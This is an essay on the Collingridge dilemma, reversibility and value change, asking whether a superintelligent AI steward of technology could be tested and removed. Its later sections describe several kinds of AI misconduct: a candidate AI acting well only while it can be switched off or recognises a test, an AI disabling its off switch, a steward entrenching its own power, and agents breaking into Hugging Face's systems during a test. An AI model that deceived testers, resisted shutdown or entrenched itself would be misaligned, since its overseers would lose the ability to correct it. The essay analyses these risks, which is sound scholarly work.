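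Croy agrees that corrigibility is valuable, but he argues that Collingridge gives nobody any way to decide how much of it to buy. His objection goes roughly like this:

1. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to watch for errors and be ready to correct them.
2. No developer can spend everything on this, so each has to decide how much to spend.
3. The right amount depends on how often errors will occur and how severe they will be.
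4. Early in a technology's life, according to Collingridge, nobody can predict its effects.
5. So nobody can follow his advice sensibly at the stage when he thinks it matters most.

Croy argues that if people in 1908 could not foresee what cars would do to the air, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. They had not thought of monitoring the air for pollution from cars, and they lacked the instruments to do it.

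Collingridge's answer to line 3 was that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, by how quickly it responds and how much it costs to change, without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that nobody develops a technology for the sake of flexibility. People want benefits that exceed costs, and to judge that, they need to know about the surroundings. Even if mistakes are certain to occur, they could be rare or trivial. If a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be at least as reasonable.

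Croy makes a similar complaint about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want more good options, and they can recognise those only by predicting where they lead. De Jong points out that designers have the same difficulty, because they need some foresight about problems to make a technology adaptable. A manufacturer in 1908 who made engines easy to replace would have helped later drivers deal with exhaust fumes, but not with suburbs that people can reach only by car.

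If two designs cost the same and do equally well when nothing goes wrong, it is better to choose the one that is easier to withdraw, whatever the probability of harm. Croy therefore goes too far in concluding that people who know nothing about a technology's future have no reason to prefer the corrigible path and may as well choose at random. But his objection is serious for most reversible designs, because they cost more.

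### The value of being able to learn

Economists have a way of working out what a reversible choice is worth. It goes back to two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

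Fisher later set out a simple version of the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a piece of wild land now or wait one period. Development is irreversible, and by the next period the planner will know how much the land is worth in either state. Let *P* be its later worth if preserved and *D* its later worth if developed. As long as the planner leaves the land alone for now, the chance to learn before choosing is worth

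$$E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P], E[D])$$

where *E* means the expected value. The left-hand term is what the planner can expect by learning first and then choosing, and the right-hand term is what she can expect by choosing now on the basis of averages. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value. It is never negative, because a planner who learns something can still do what she would have done anyway.

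The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases. A planner who has to settle the forest's future today should clear it at once, because that has a higher expected value than committing to preserve it for good. A planner who can wait will keep the forest if it turns out to be very valuable, for 320, and clear it if it doesn't, for 140. On average, waiting is worth more than either commitment. The OECD counts only the difference in value between waiting and the better commitment as quasi-option value.

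Fisher stresses that the option to wait has value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. What she learns is useful only if she can still act on it. People in 1960 could have kept every CFC refrigerator easy to replace, but this would have gained them nothing until someone studied what CFCs do in the stratosphere.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as in the OECD's example of global warming. Governments that delay avoid sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary, but the planet warms in the meantime, and they may be unable to reverse that. A steward that always chose the technology with the lowest sunk cost could therefore let permanent damage continue.

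The few attempts to measure quasi-option value have given very different results, so a steward could not apply a standard percentage to all technologies. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but ordinary questions about what forests are worth mattered much more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what they would have paid for the improvement.

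### What to pay for a way out

The same reasoning applies to a technology that a steward could introduce in either a permanent or a reversible form. Suppose it is worth 100 if harmless and −150 if harmful. With the reversible form, the steward discovers the harm and withdraws the technology in time, so it loses only 30. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the expected values are

$$\text{permanent: } 0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 150 = 25 \qquad\qquad \text{reversible: } 0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 30 = 61$$

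so the steward should pay up to 36 for reversibility. At a 5 per cent chance of harm, the expected values are 87.5 and 93.5, and reversibility is worth at most 6. In general, it is worth 120 times the probability of harm, since 120 is the loss that it prevents.

This holds only up to a probability of 40 per cent. Above that, the permanent form is worse than not having the technology, so the steward's alternative to the reversible form is to refuse the technology. Reversibility is worth 48 at 40 per cent and less at higher probabilities, and above about 77 per cent even the reversible form is not worth having. On these numbers, the steward should never give up more than 48 for reversibility.

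The loss is limited to 30 only if the steward notices the harm in time. If it has an even chance of noticing, reversibility is worth 18 instead of 36 when the chance of harm is 30 per cent. A steward that spent its whole budget on making technologies easy to withdraw, and nothing on finding out whether to withdraw them, would waste the money.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation partly answers Croy, because the steward doesn't need an exact probability. If reversibility lowers the payoff by 20, it is the best choice whenever the chance of harm is between about 17 and 62 per cent. Below that range, the permanent form is better, and above it the steward should refuse. A rough forecast may be enough to show that a technology falls inside the range.

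But if the steward knows only that the chance is between 1 and 30 per cent, reversibility might be worth anywhere from 1.2 to 36, and the steward cannot calculate whether it is worth giving up 20. It could instead use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 for refusing, −50 for the reversible form and −150 for the permanent form, so a steward that followed this rule would refuse. It would also refuse every other technology that could do any net harm.

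Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what the steward gets and the best it could have got. The greatest possible regret is 100 if the steward refuses the technology (because it might have been harmless), 150 if it introduces the permanent form and 50 if it introduces the reversible one. The steward would therefore choose the reversible form, which it would never do under the previous rule. It would keep choosing that form until the price of reversibility reached 70, even though no probability of harm justifies a price above 48.

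Even these rules require the steward to know the amounts at stake. Under ignorance, the figures of −150 and −30 are guesses too, because nobody can put a price on escaping a harm that nobody has imagined. The OECD points out that waiting may reveal unknown probabilities, which is a good reason to wait if doing so is cheap. But to decide how much to spend on being able to wait, the steward needs some idea of what it might learn. Croy's objection therefore still holds wherever the ignorance is deep and reversibility is expensive.

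His own proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He would always include some corrigible options among the alternatives under development, rather than make every technology corrigible. A steward could do this without knowing much, because it would be paying for a few alternatives instead of redesigning everything. But this would protect people only if the corrigible options were ready when people needed them.

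### What partial foresight changes

A superintelligent steward could often make technologies reversible at a lower price than people can. If it cut the price in the example from 20 to 2, reversibility would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 1.7 per cent, up to the chance at which the steward should refuse the technology. It could also estimate the chance of harm from its own record. If 50 of the 10,000 technologies it had approved turned out to be harmful, it could start by assuming a 0.5 per cent chance for the next one.

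However, better foresight can also make reversibility seem less worthwhile, because as a steward gets better at rejecting harmful technologies, the ones it approves become safer. When an approved technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, reversibility is worth only 0.12. A steward that looked at each technology separately might reasonably stop keeping them reversible, and would then be unprepared for the harms that its forecasts missed.

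The steward's record might not include the rare disasters that make reversibility valuable. Suppose one approved technology in 10,000 does a million units of damage instead of 150. Being able to prevent that damage would be worth about 100 units per technology, as much as a harmless technology is worth in the example. But a steward that had approved 5,000 technologies would have a 61 per cent chance of never having seen such a case. It would then conclude from its excellent record that reversibility was worth almost nothing.

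Collingridge's idea of judging the system alone is more useful here than Croy allows. People can often foresee that an effect would be hard to reverse without knowing whether it would be harmful. A chemist in 1928 could have worked out from the stability of CFCs that they would stay in the air for a long time. A steward could use such signs to decide where to put the most resources, giving priority to substances that persist, things that copy themselves, and systems that many others depend on. It still wouldn't know exactly how much each technology needed, but this would be better than an equal split.

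It would also have fewer drawbacks than making everything reversible. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* warns that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling see a tension between this advice and problems such as climate change, which seem to require large and rapid transformations. A steward that always followed the advice would bring technological change close to a halt and lose the benefits of that change.

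### What no design makes reversible

Sunstein (2008) complains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility remains poorly defined. Because time runs in one direction, any loss is in a sense irreversible, and a steward that tried to avoid every such loss could do nothing. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it and how far they could undo it if they tried. Some effects would fade little and be hard to undo, however carefully the steward designed the technology.

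Published knowledge is hard to withdraw. If a million people have copied a dangerous method and the steward destroys 99.99 per cent of the copies, 100 are left, and some readers will remember what they read. Knowledge can also undo older protections. De Jong gives the example of quantum computing, which could defeat the methods that now keep data secure. If somebody had stored secret messages and used such a computer to read them, destroying the computer would not make the messages secret again. A steward could delay publication, but then outsiders could not check its work.

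Organisms that reproduce in the wild may become more common after the steward stops releasing them. If a population doubles every month and the steward kills 99.9 per cent of it, the population is back to its old size in ten months. The steward could help a great deal by designing an organism to need a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but among trillions of copies a few might mutate and survive without it.

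Extinction is permanent today, although the steward might learn to recreate species from stored DNA. It could do this only for species it had sampled, and the OECD notes that many millions of species have never been screened for what they might offer. Recreating a species also would not bring back the other species it lived among or what its members had learned from one another. The OECD similarly notes that a regrown forest may look just like the original but differ ecologically.

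Technologies that create beings with claims of their own are hard to reverse for a different reason. Suppose a technology produces conscious digital minds, or children with an engineered trait, and the steward later decides that it was a mistake. The steward can stop creating more of them, although those who already exist may want others like themselves to exist. But it would be wrong to withdraw the existing ones, because that would mean killing them. Even a perfectly tested off switch would therefore not make the decision reversible.

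For all four, the steward has to decide before the technology leaves its control, using whatever foresight it has. It can keep the choice open only by refusing the technology for now.

### Who decides when to reverse

Collingridge wanted debate about a technology to continue for as long as possible, even after it is entrenched. But Genus and Stirling criticise him for saying too little about who should take part. He doesn't explain how to identify in advance the people a technology will affect, bring them into the decision, or give them real influence when others are much more powerful.

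A technology can be reversible for one person and not for another, so whether a decision to introduce it was corrigible depends on whose losses the steward counts. Suppose a steward introduces farm machines and withdraws them ten years later because they are ruining the soil. The withdrawal corrects the steward's mistake, but a farmer who sold his animals and sent his children to work in the city cannot get his old life back. His neighbour, who never bought a machine, loses nothing.

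*Who Can Change Course?* describes what an institution needs for complaints to lead to changes. People must be able to record evidence and reach an authority that can act, and the authority must give reasons that others can review. An advisory panel isn't enough if its findings never reach the people who control the technology. Keeping a technology after a complaint can be consistent with corrigibility, as long as the authority records its reasons and can revise its decision later.

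A steward could easily meet the practical requirements, since it has the power it needs, but it would still have to decide between people who disagree. Suppose an implant cures severe pain for a million people but slowly damages the memory of 50,000 others, and nobody can predict who will be harmed. The cured patients may want to keep it, while the harmed patients may want the steward to withdraw it from everyone. Collingridge's criteria favour an implant that surgeons can remove cheaply, but they don't determine which group should prevail. If the steward lets each patient choose, it still has to decide whether to offer the implant to new patients.

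The same problem arises over who has to use the alternatives. If a tenth of the population must keep using older refrigerators so that everyone else has something to fall back on, the steward could ask for volunteers, hold a lottery or pay people to do it. Payment seems the fairest option in a rich society, but in an unequal one the poor would keep the old refrigerators.

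## What if a technology changes the standards by which it is judged?

A steward that can withdraw a technology still has to decide whether it has turned out badly. For asbestos this was a question of fact, because everyone in the debate agreed that scarred lungs are bad. But a technology can change people's views of what is bad. If the steward then asks users whether they want to keep the technology, they will judge it by standards it helped form.

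A technology that changes the standards by which it is judged creates a moral version of the Collingridge dilemma. While the technology is new, nobody knows how it will change moral standards, so people can judge it only by the standards they already have. Later, when its influence is plain, they judge it by the standards it has changed. Sollie points out in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that people assessing a new technology are unsure how to weigh moral considerations, as well as what will happen. Even a perfect forecast of the effects would not settle how to weigh them. Keeping the technology reversible doesn't help much, since few people ask to reverse a change they have come to approve of.

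### How technologies change morality

*Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) sets out a theory of technomoral change that Swierstra developed with colleagues. He argues that, most of the time, morality consists of routines that people follow without thinking. A new technology can disturb a routine and start an argument, which may lead people to adopt a new routine.

A technology can change standards by producing new knowledge. Offering a guest a cigarette was polite until X-rays and statistics linked smoking to cancer. A technology can also create new duties by giving people new abilities, just as someone who can swim may have a duty to rescue a drowning man that a non-swimmer doesn't have. A test for hereditary disease turns what used to be fate into something like a choice, and other people may then expect parents to justify it. In 1996 the parents of a severely disabled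 Dutch child sued a hospital because a gynaecologist had thought it unnecessary to test the foetus, despite the family's known history of hereditary disease.

Swierstra thinks people mostly share the same values and differ in how strongly they hold each one. He compares morality to a field of forces, in which a technology strengthens some values and weakens others.

### The contraceptive pill

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and it reached the Netherlands a few years later. At the time, the prevailing Dutch morality confined sex to marriage, and people considered marital rape logically and legally impossible. Within a few decades, most Dutch people accepted sex before marriage, and marital rape had become a crime.

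According to Swierstra, the pill weakened the rule of chastity by removing the risk of pregnancy that had helped enforce it. It also changed what doctors thought they should do. Earlier contraceptives often failed, and most Dutch general practitioners discouraged them for fear of sharing responsibility for the abortions that followed. Because the pill was reliable, a doctor who wanted fewer abortions had a reason to prescribe it.

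In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) gives the pill a smaller role, because many Dutch people's private values had begun to shift before it arrived, although the public standard had not. He describes how everyone in a group can privately reject a norm and still follow it because each person thinks the others accept it. In such a group, a technology may partly reveal a change that has already happened. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* says scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the change the pill caused.

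The pill had surprisingly little influence on the Dutch abortion rate. Van de Poel reports the researcher Ketting's explanation that people came to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they were less willing to accept an accidental one. If, for example, accidental pregnancies fell from 1,000 to 400 a year after the pill was introduced, but the share ending in abortion rose from 10 to 25 per cent, there would still be 100 abortions a year. A forecaster who knew exactly how reliable the pill was, but assumed that attitudes would stay the same, would have predicted 40. A steward therefore has to forecast moral change to predict even the ordinary effects of a technology.

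### The ventilator and the definition of death

From the early 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating when instruments detected no activity in the brain. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the confusion that followed. A neurologist who wrote about such patients in 1955 said that doctors had no language to describe them. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII what to do, and he replied that doctors would have to define death themselves. One American newspaper took him to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another took him to mean that they could stop.

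Surgeons had meanwhile begun to transplant organs. The first successful kidney transplant took place in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. Surgeons needed organs from bodies that had not completely shut down, but they could take vital organs only from the dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death, and most doctors soon accepted them.

The rule about taking organs from the dead stayed the same, but the definition of "dead" changed. A surgeon who removed the heart of a patient on a ventilator was killing him under the old definition, but under the new one the patient had already died.

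Some members of the committee wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, and critics say this influenced the result too much. If so, people who wanted to use a technology helped rewrite the standard for judging it. But doctors also had to decide what to do about patients whom the old definition would have counted as alive for as long as the machine ran.

Nickel and colleagues use this history to criticise Swierstra. They think the idea of one routine replacing another leaves out the 10 to 15 years in which doctors, the Church and the public did not know which standard applied. A steward that surveyed people in 1960 would have found widespread uncertainty rather than clear support for the old standard or a new one.

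### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

That period of uncertainty may be a good time to study how standards change. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, to see how people explained what privacy meant to them. Privacy is commonly defined as control over information about oneself. According to Nickel and colleagues, the ways people used Glass did not fit that definition, and other ideas of privacy emerged alongside it, concerning being in public, communicating, forming an identity, and experiencing and remembering events. For instance, someone might dislike talking to a friend who is wearing a camera even if she doesn't care who sees the recording.

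Kudina and Verbeek propose this kind of study, of what they call "morality in the making", as a modest, evidence-based form of anticipation. Researchers would observe standards as they start to change, while the device is still easy to alter, instead of guessing what people will value in 50 years or waiting until their views have settled. They might not even have to wait for the device, since, as Nickel and colleagues note, a technology can unsettle people's values before anyone has used it.

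Early discussions are weak evidence of where standards will end up. People who comment online may differ from those who don't, and many commenters have probably never used the device. *Glass Half Empty*, a law review essay, attributes some of the resistance to Glass to status quo bias. It points out that writing, cameras and smartphones would also have looked like alarming shifts from forgetting to remembering, and concludes that privacy law should lag behind technology. This is a fair warning about first impressions, but people's acceptance of smartphones doesn't prove they were right to accept them, because if people get used to almost anything, they would have accepted a harmful device too.

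De Jong recommends that early ethical work examine the hopes and promises attached to a technology, and who has the power to shape them. A superintelligent steward would probably make most of these promises itself, so in doing this work it would partly be studying its own influence.

A steward could combine such studies with a staged rollout. Suppose that in each of two similar towns, 30 per cent of people think it acceptable for a stranger to film them. The steward gives camera glasses to one town. Five years later, 70 per cent of people there think it acceptable, compared with 40 per cent in the other town, so the glasses probably account for about 30 points of the 40-point rise. The steward could then estimate how much the glasses had changed people's standards, but it would still have to decide whether to judge them by the standards people held before the rollout or by those they held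 afterwards.

### Keeping the standards it had at approval

The steward could always judge a technology by the standards the steward held when it approved that technology. The technology then couldn't change the standards used to judge it. For example, if the steward approved a surveillance system on the condition that people could always refuse it, the steward would keep enforcing that condition even after most people had stopped caring about it.

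A steward could probably maintain such a policy. Forethought gives two examples of technologies that changed values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. But Forethought argues that a dominant AI institution could resist such changes, because it is implausible that a new technology would give a powerless group with different values enough of an advantage to overpower the institution.

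This argument applies to the steward's values but not to those of its subjects. A technology as influential as the printing press could still change the whole population's values while the steward's stayed the same. Suppose everyone starts out holding one of the steward's standards, and the share who hold it falls by a tenth in each generation. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, 12 per cent would still hold it.

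The strongest objection to fixed standards is that they preserve moral mistakes. A steward that had adopted the prevailing Dutch morality of 1960 would still refuse to punish marital rape. Swierstra complains that both promoters and critics of new technologies judge them by current morality, as if only technology could improve.

Fixed standards can also fail to cover new cases, as the old definition of death did. A steward that kept its values in stored digital minds could start up a copy from 1950, explain ventilators to it and ask for its judgment. But the mind might answer differently after meeting the family of a patient on a ventilator than after meeting someone who needed a kidney. If copies that learned about ventilators in different ways disagreed, the steward would have to decide which to follow.

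### Following its subjects' standards

The steward could instead judge each technology by the standards of the people now living with it. They are the ones it affects, and they know things that earlier judges could not. Van de Poel thinks moral knowledge probably depends on relevant experience, and nobody has experience with a new technology.

However, such a steward could approve almost anything that makes people content with it. Suppose it can introduce either a medicine that raises people's satisfaction with their lives by 5 points, or an implant that cures no illness but lowers their expectations, which raises their satisfaction by 8. If it goes by people's opinions afterwards, it should choose the implant. Looking for the best results would lead it to technologies that change the people judging them, even if it intended no harm.

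The steward could try asking people whether they want to be content in this way. Van de Poel describes a view on which values correspond to what people want to want. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he didn't want it. This test would detect a technology that left people uneasy about their own contentment, but a more thorough implant would remove the unease too.

Another safeguard would be to require approval from both people who had not yet used the technology and people who had. This would exclude the implant if people understood beforehand what it did. But it would also let first reactions block a technology, and Swierstra mentions that vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation all shocked people at first.

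### Forecasting the later standards

A steward that forecasts people's reactions well could try to judge a technology in advance by the standards people will eventually hold. It would then avoid both preserving old prejudices and waiting for the technology to become entrenched.

The difficulty is that the later standards depend on what the steward approves. Imagine that it forecasts two futures, one in which everybody records everything and one in which nobody does, and works out how the people in each would rate both:

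| | Rating by people raised with recording | Rating by people raised without it |
|---|---|---|
| World with recording | 8 | −6 |
| World without recording | 2 | 5 |

Each group prefers its own world, so whichever choice the steward makes, it will find that it was right. Even with a perfect forecast, the steward may not know what to do. Averaging the two groups' scores gives 1 for the world with recording and 3.5 for the world without, but the steward would have to justify counting the groups equally when only one of them will ever exist. It would also have to choose which date's standards to use, since people may hold different standards in 50 years than in 500.

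The choice would be easier if some standards were better than others, not just more popular. Van de Poel separates a change in people's values from a change in what is right. He doubts that the pill changed what was morally acceptable, though it helped change what people accepted. On that view, either the earlier or the later judges were mistaken, and the steward should ask which had better grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether values exist independently of what people want, and those who think so have trouble explaining how anyone comes to know them. Forethought mentions that all institutions willing to reflect deeply might end up behaving in much the same way. The steward's starting point would then matter less, but nobody knows whether this would happen.

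### Controlling how standards change

Van de Poel also suggests treating a change of values as a change in what people have good reason to believe. A steward could use this idea without settling what values are, by asking how people came to change their minds. The Dutch doctors still aimed to prevent abortions but learned a new fact about how to do it, which their earlier selves would have accepted as a reason to change. People with the implant changed their minds without learning anything. The new definition of death falls somewhere in between, because some of the reasons for it concerned patients and others concerned the supply of organs.

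This test has a drawback, because people do not always recognise a good reason when they first hear it. Many husbands in 1960 might have dismissed what their wives could have told them about marital rape.

Forethought suggests that an institution might do well to resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It also mentions basic human rights as something people might want to make permanent. For a steward, this combination looks better than any of the three policies alone. It would protect people from some of the worst things they might be led to accept, while letting them correct most of the steward's other standards.

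But a technology can influence how people vote and reflect. The steward would therefore need a permanent rule against technologies that change people's judgement without giving them reasons, and it would have to decide what the rule covers. A drug for depression changes how people judge their lives, also without giving them reasons. Many patients are glad of the change, and a rule strict enough to exclude the implant might deny them the drug.

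## Could the steward itself be judged before it was too late?

A superintelligent AI in charge of a civilisation's technology would itself be a new technology, so the people deciding whether to install one would face the Collingridge dilemma before the steward did. They could not fully know how it would use its power until it had that power, and by then they might be unable to take it back. They would also have to decide without its help. A steward might forecast the effects of a refrigerant very well, but they would be foolish to rely on its forecast of its own conduct unless they already trusted it.

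### Testing a candidate

People could learn something about the steward in advance. Forethought points out that developers could test an AI in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and might learn to read its thoughts directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that, with enough time and effort, developers could reliably give an AI the goals they intend, but wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how, and that people understood advanced AI less well than they understood one another.

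No test can give a candidate steward real, uncontested power. A candidate that its developers can still switch off has reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a candidate has bad aims. If a candidate with bad aims had a 50 per cent chance of revealing them during a ten-year trial, a clean trial would lower that estimate to 11 per cent. If it had only a 5 per cent chance of revealing them, a clean trial would lower the estimate only to 19 per cent. The second case is more plausible for a superintelligence, which could probably recognise a test and work out what the testers wanted to see.

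People could let the candidate govern one city first. This trial would be more realistic, but a national government could still overrule the candidate, so it would show only how the candidate governs under supervision.

Other AI systems could help with testing, but people would have to trust those too. People might start with a system simple enough to check themselves, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and continue until they reached the candidate. If this took ten checks and each was 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60 per cent.

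### Why a steward would be hard to remove

Foreign armies ended some of the worst governments in history. Forethought's example is Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Other governments ended when a ruler died or soldiers joined a rebellion. A steward with uncontested power would have no foreign enemies, would not age, and could replace soldiers with machines that obey it.

MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, describes how a government that can't yet make its power permanent could eventually do so. Its leaders first make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and he thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity.

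Some invented numbers show what this means for people who want to judge a steward by its record. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on. The chance that it never loses power is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

More than half of the 19 per cent chance of ever removing the steward falls in the first ten years. If its faults took 20 years to appear, as the cancers from DES did, people would discover them after most of that chance had passed. If the risk of removal stayed at 10 per cent in every term, the steward would be almost certain to lose power eventually, but it would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten terms, or 10,230 years.

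Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process more hopefully. A society could begin by making itself stable for a few decades, then extend this to a few hundred years as it learned more about AI and became surer of its values. At the start, it would not need all the technology or a final decision about what to preserve.

In both accounts the terms get longer, so it matters who extends them. Longer terms reflect better evidence if people who can still refuse a second term grant one because the first went well, but they reflect only the steward's growing strength if it extends its own term because it can. The first process can easily turn into the second. Finnveden and his colleagues expect that once a society has set up things such as central enforcement, making it much more stable might take little extra effort. A steward that controlled the police during its trial term would already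 have most of what it needed to stay in power.

Elections would not be enough to prevent this, because a steward that had designed the voters could win every vote honestly. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and he thinks a regime could create a population that sincerely supports it.

### Two kinds of corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Collingridge used the word for decisions that are easy to correct.

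An AI can resist correction without fearing death. Suppose that continuing to work has a value of 10 under its goals, being shut down has a value of 0, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its operators will press the off switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 7. If the AI can disable the switch by giving up 1, the expected value is 9, so it disables the switch.

Soares and colleagues examined compensating the AI so that it values being shut down as much as continuing. In the example, the AI expects a value of 10 from leaving the switch alone and 9 from disabling it, so it no longer interferes. But if the switch breaks by accident, the AI has no reason to give up even 0.1 to repair it, because it expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible AI to avoid deceiving its programmers and to ensure that any new AI it built would accept correction too.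 None of the designs they considered met all their requirements.

A steward would need to be corrigible in their sense, so that it accepted correction, and the decision to install it would need to be corrigible in Collingridge's, so that people could still reverse it. Suppose a steward would stand down whenever anyone with the proper authority asked. If it ran every farm and power station, and nobody else knew how, people could not remove it without endangering their supplies of food and electricity. If people had instead kept their own engineers and ministries in good working order, but the steward resisted removal, they could not use those alternatives to replace it.

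Corrigibility also conflicts with permanence. Finnveden and his colleagues describe an institution that uses fresh copies to keep its values from drifting, but those copies would also preserve any mistake in the values. A fully corrigible steward would be only as good as whoever controlled the off switch, and if one person controlled it, that person would in effect be the steward.

### How people could lose control of today's AI

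In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide.

Barnett starts from a possible agreement between countries to ban training above a certain amount of computing and verify that their rivals comply. This relies on training an AI being harder to hide than running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Governments could therefore monitor the large data centres where companies train models much more easily than they could find every computer able to run one.

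He lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. These are continued improvement in training methods, a new and more efficient kind of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive on its own. Six others would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places governments cannot track and society's dependence on AI. He thinks governments could reverse the other four, including the political influence of AI companies.

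He cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would then need only ten chips after a little over eight years at the slowest rate, or a little over two at the fastest. By that point, anyone with a small cluster could train it.

Deleting a dangerous model might not help. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and developers make many copies during training. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival country.

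Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He therefore wants governments to act before they have clear evidence, by tracking chips, limiting the spread of chip-making equipment and developing ways to monitor data centres. This resembles Collingridge's advice to pay for flexibility when you can't predict. Croy's objection applies here too, since governments must decide how much to spend without knowing the danger. But Barnett's measures would be fairly cheap compared with a ban, and would not stop anyone from training AI.

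### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier that summer, AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring.

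OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

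So a developer can still stop a powerful system late in its development. But this was close to the easiest possible case, because OpenAI owned the model and the computers, the public did not yet depend on Astra, and the main pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, so the pauses are little evidence of whether anyone else could have made it stop.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted limiting the model's hacking abilities would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

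A promise to pause is also easy to withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, six months before OpenAI's pause.

### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

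In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society much more slowly than its abilities improve. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations, customs and laws may have to change. They find that this happens slowly in areas where mistakes endanger people. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. If so, people would see AIs do many smaller jobs before anyone could seriously propose one as steward.

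This view does not depend on foresight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can predict a powerful technology's social effects from the technology alone. Most observers were surprised that chatbots became companions to many people and that their flattery contributed to what some call "AI psychosis". Many expected AI to manipulate elections, but that has not happened.

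Slow diffusion gives people time to notice such effects, but it also lets AI become entrenched. Suppose that each year a twentieth of a country's hospitals, courts and power companies hand their decisions to AI and lay off the staff who used to make them. After 20 years, AI would be making all of these decisions, though no one had voted to install a steward. People would know a great deal about how it behaved, but nobody would be left to take over from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, makes the related point that a change can come slowly and still be unlike any earlier one.

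Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that slow diffusion protects jobs better than it protects people from attack, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a whole organisation to change. They still oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI out of people's hands. Nuclear controls work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck for AI and think restricting access to it could gain a few months at most. They would rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. Software has long been better than any person at finding security flaws, and although such software was freely available, it ended up mainly helping defenders.

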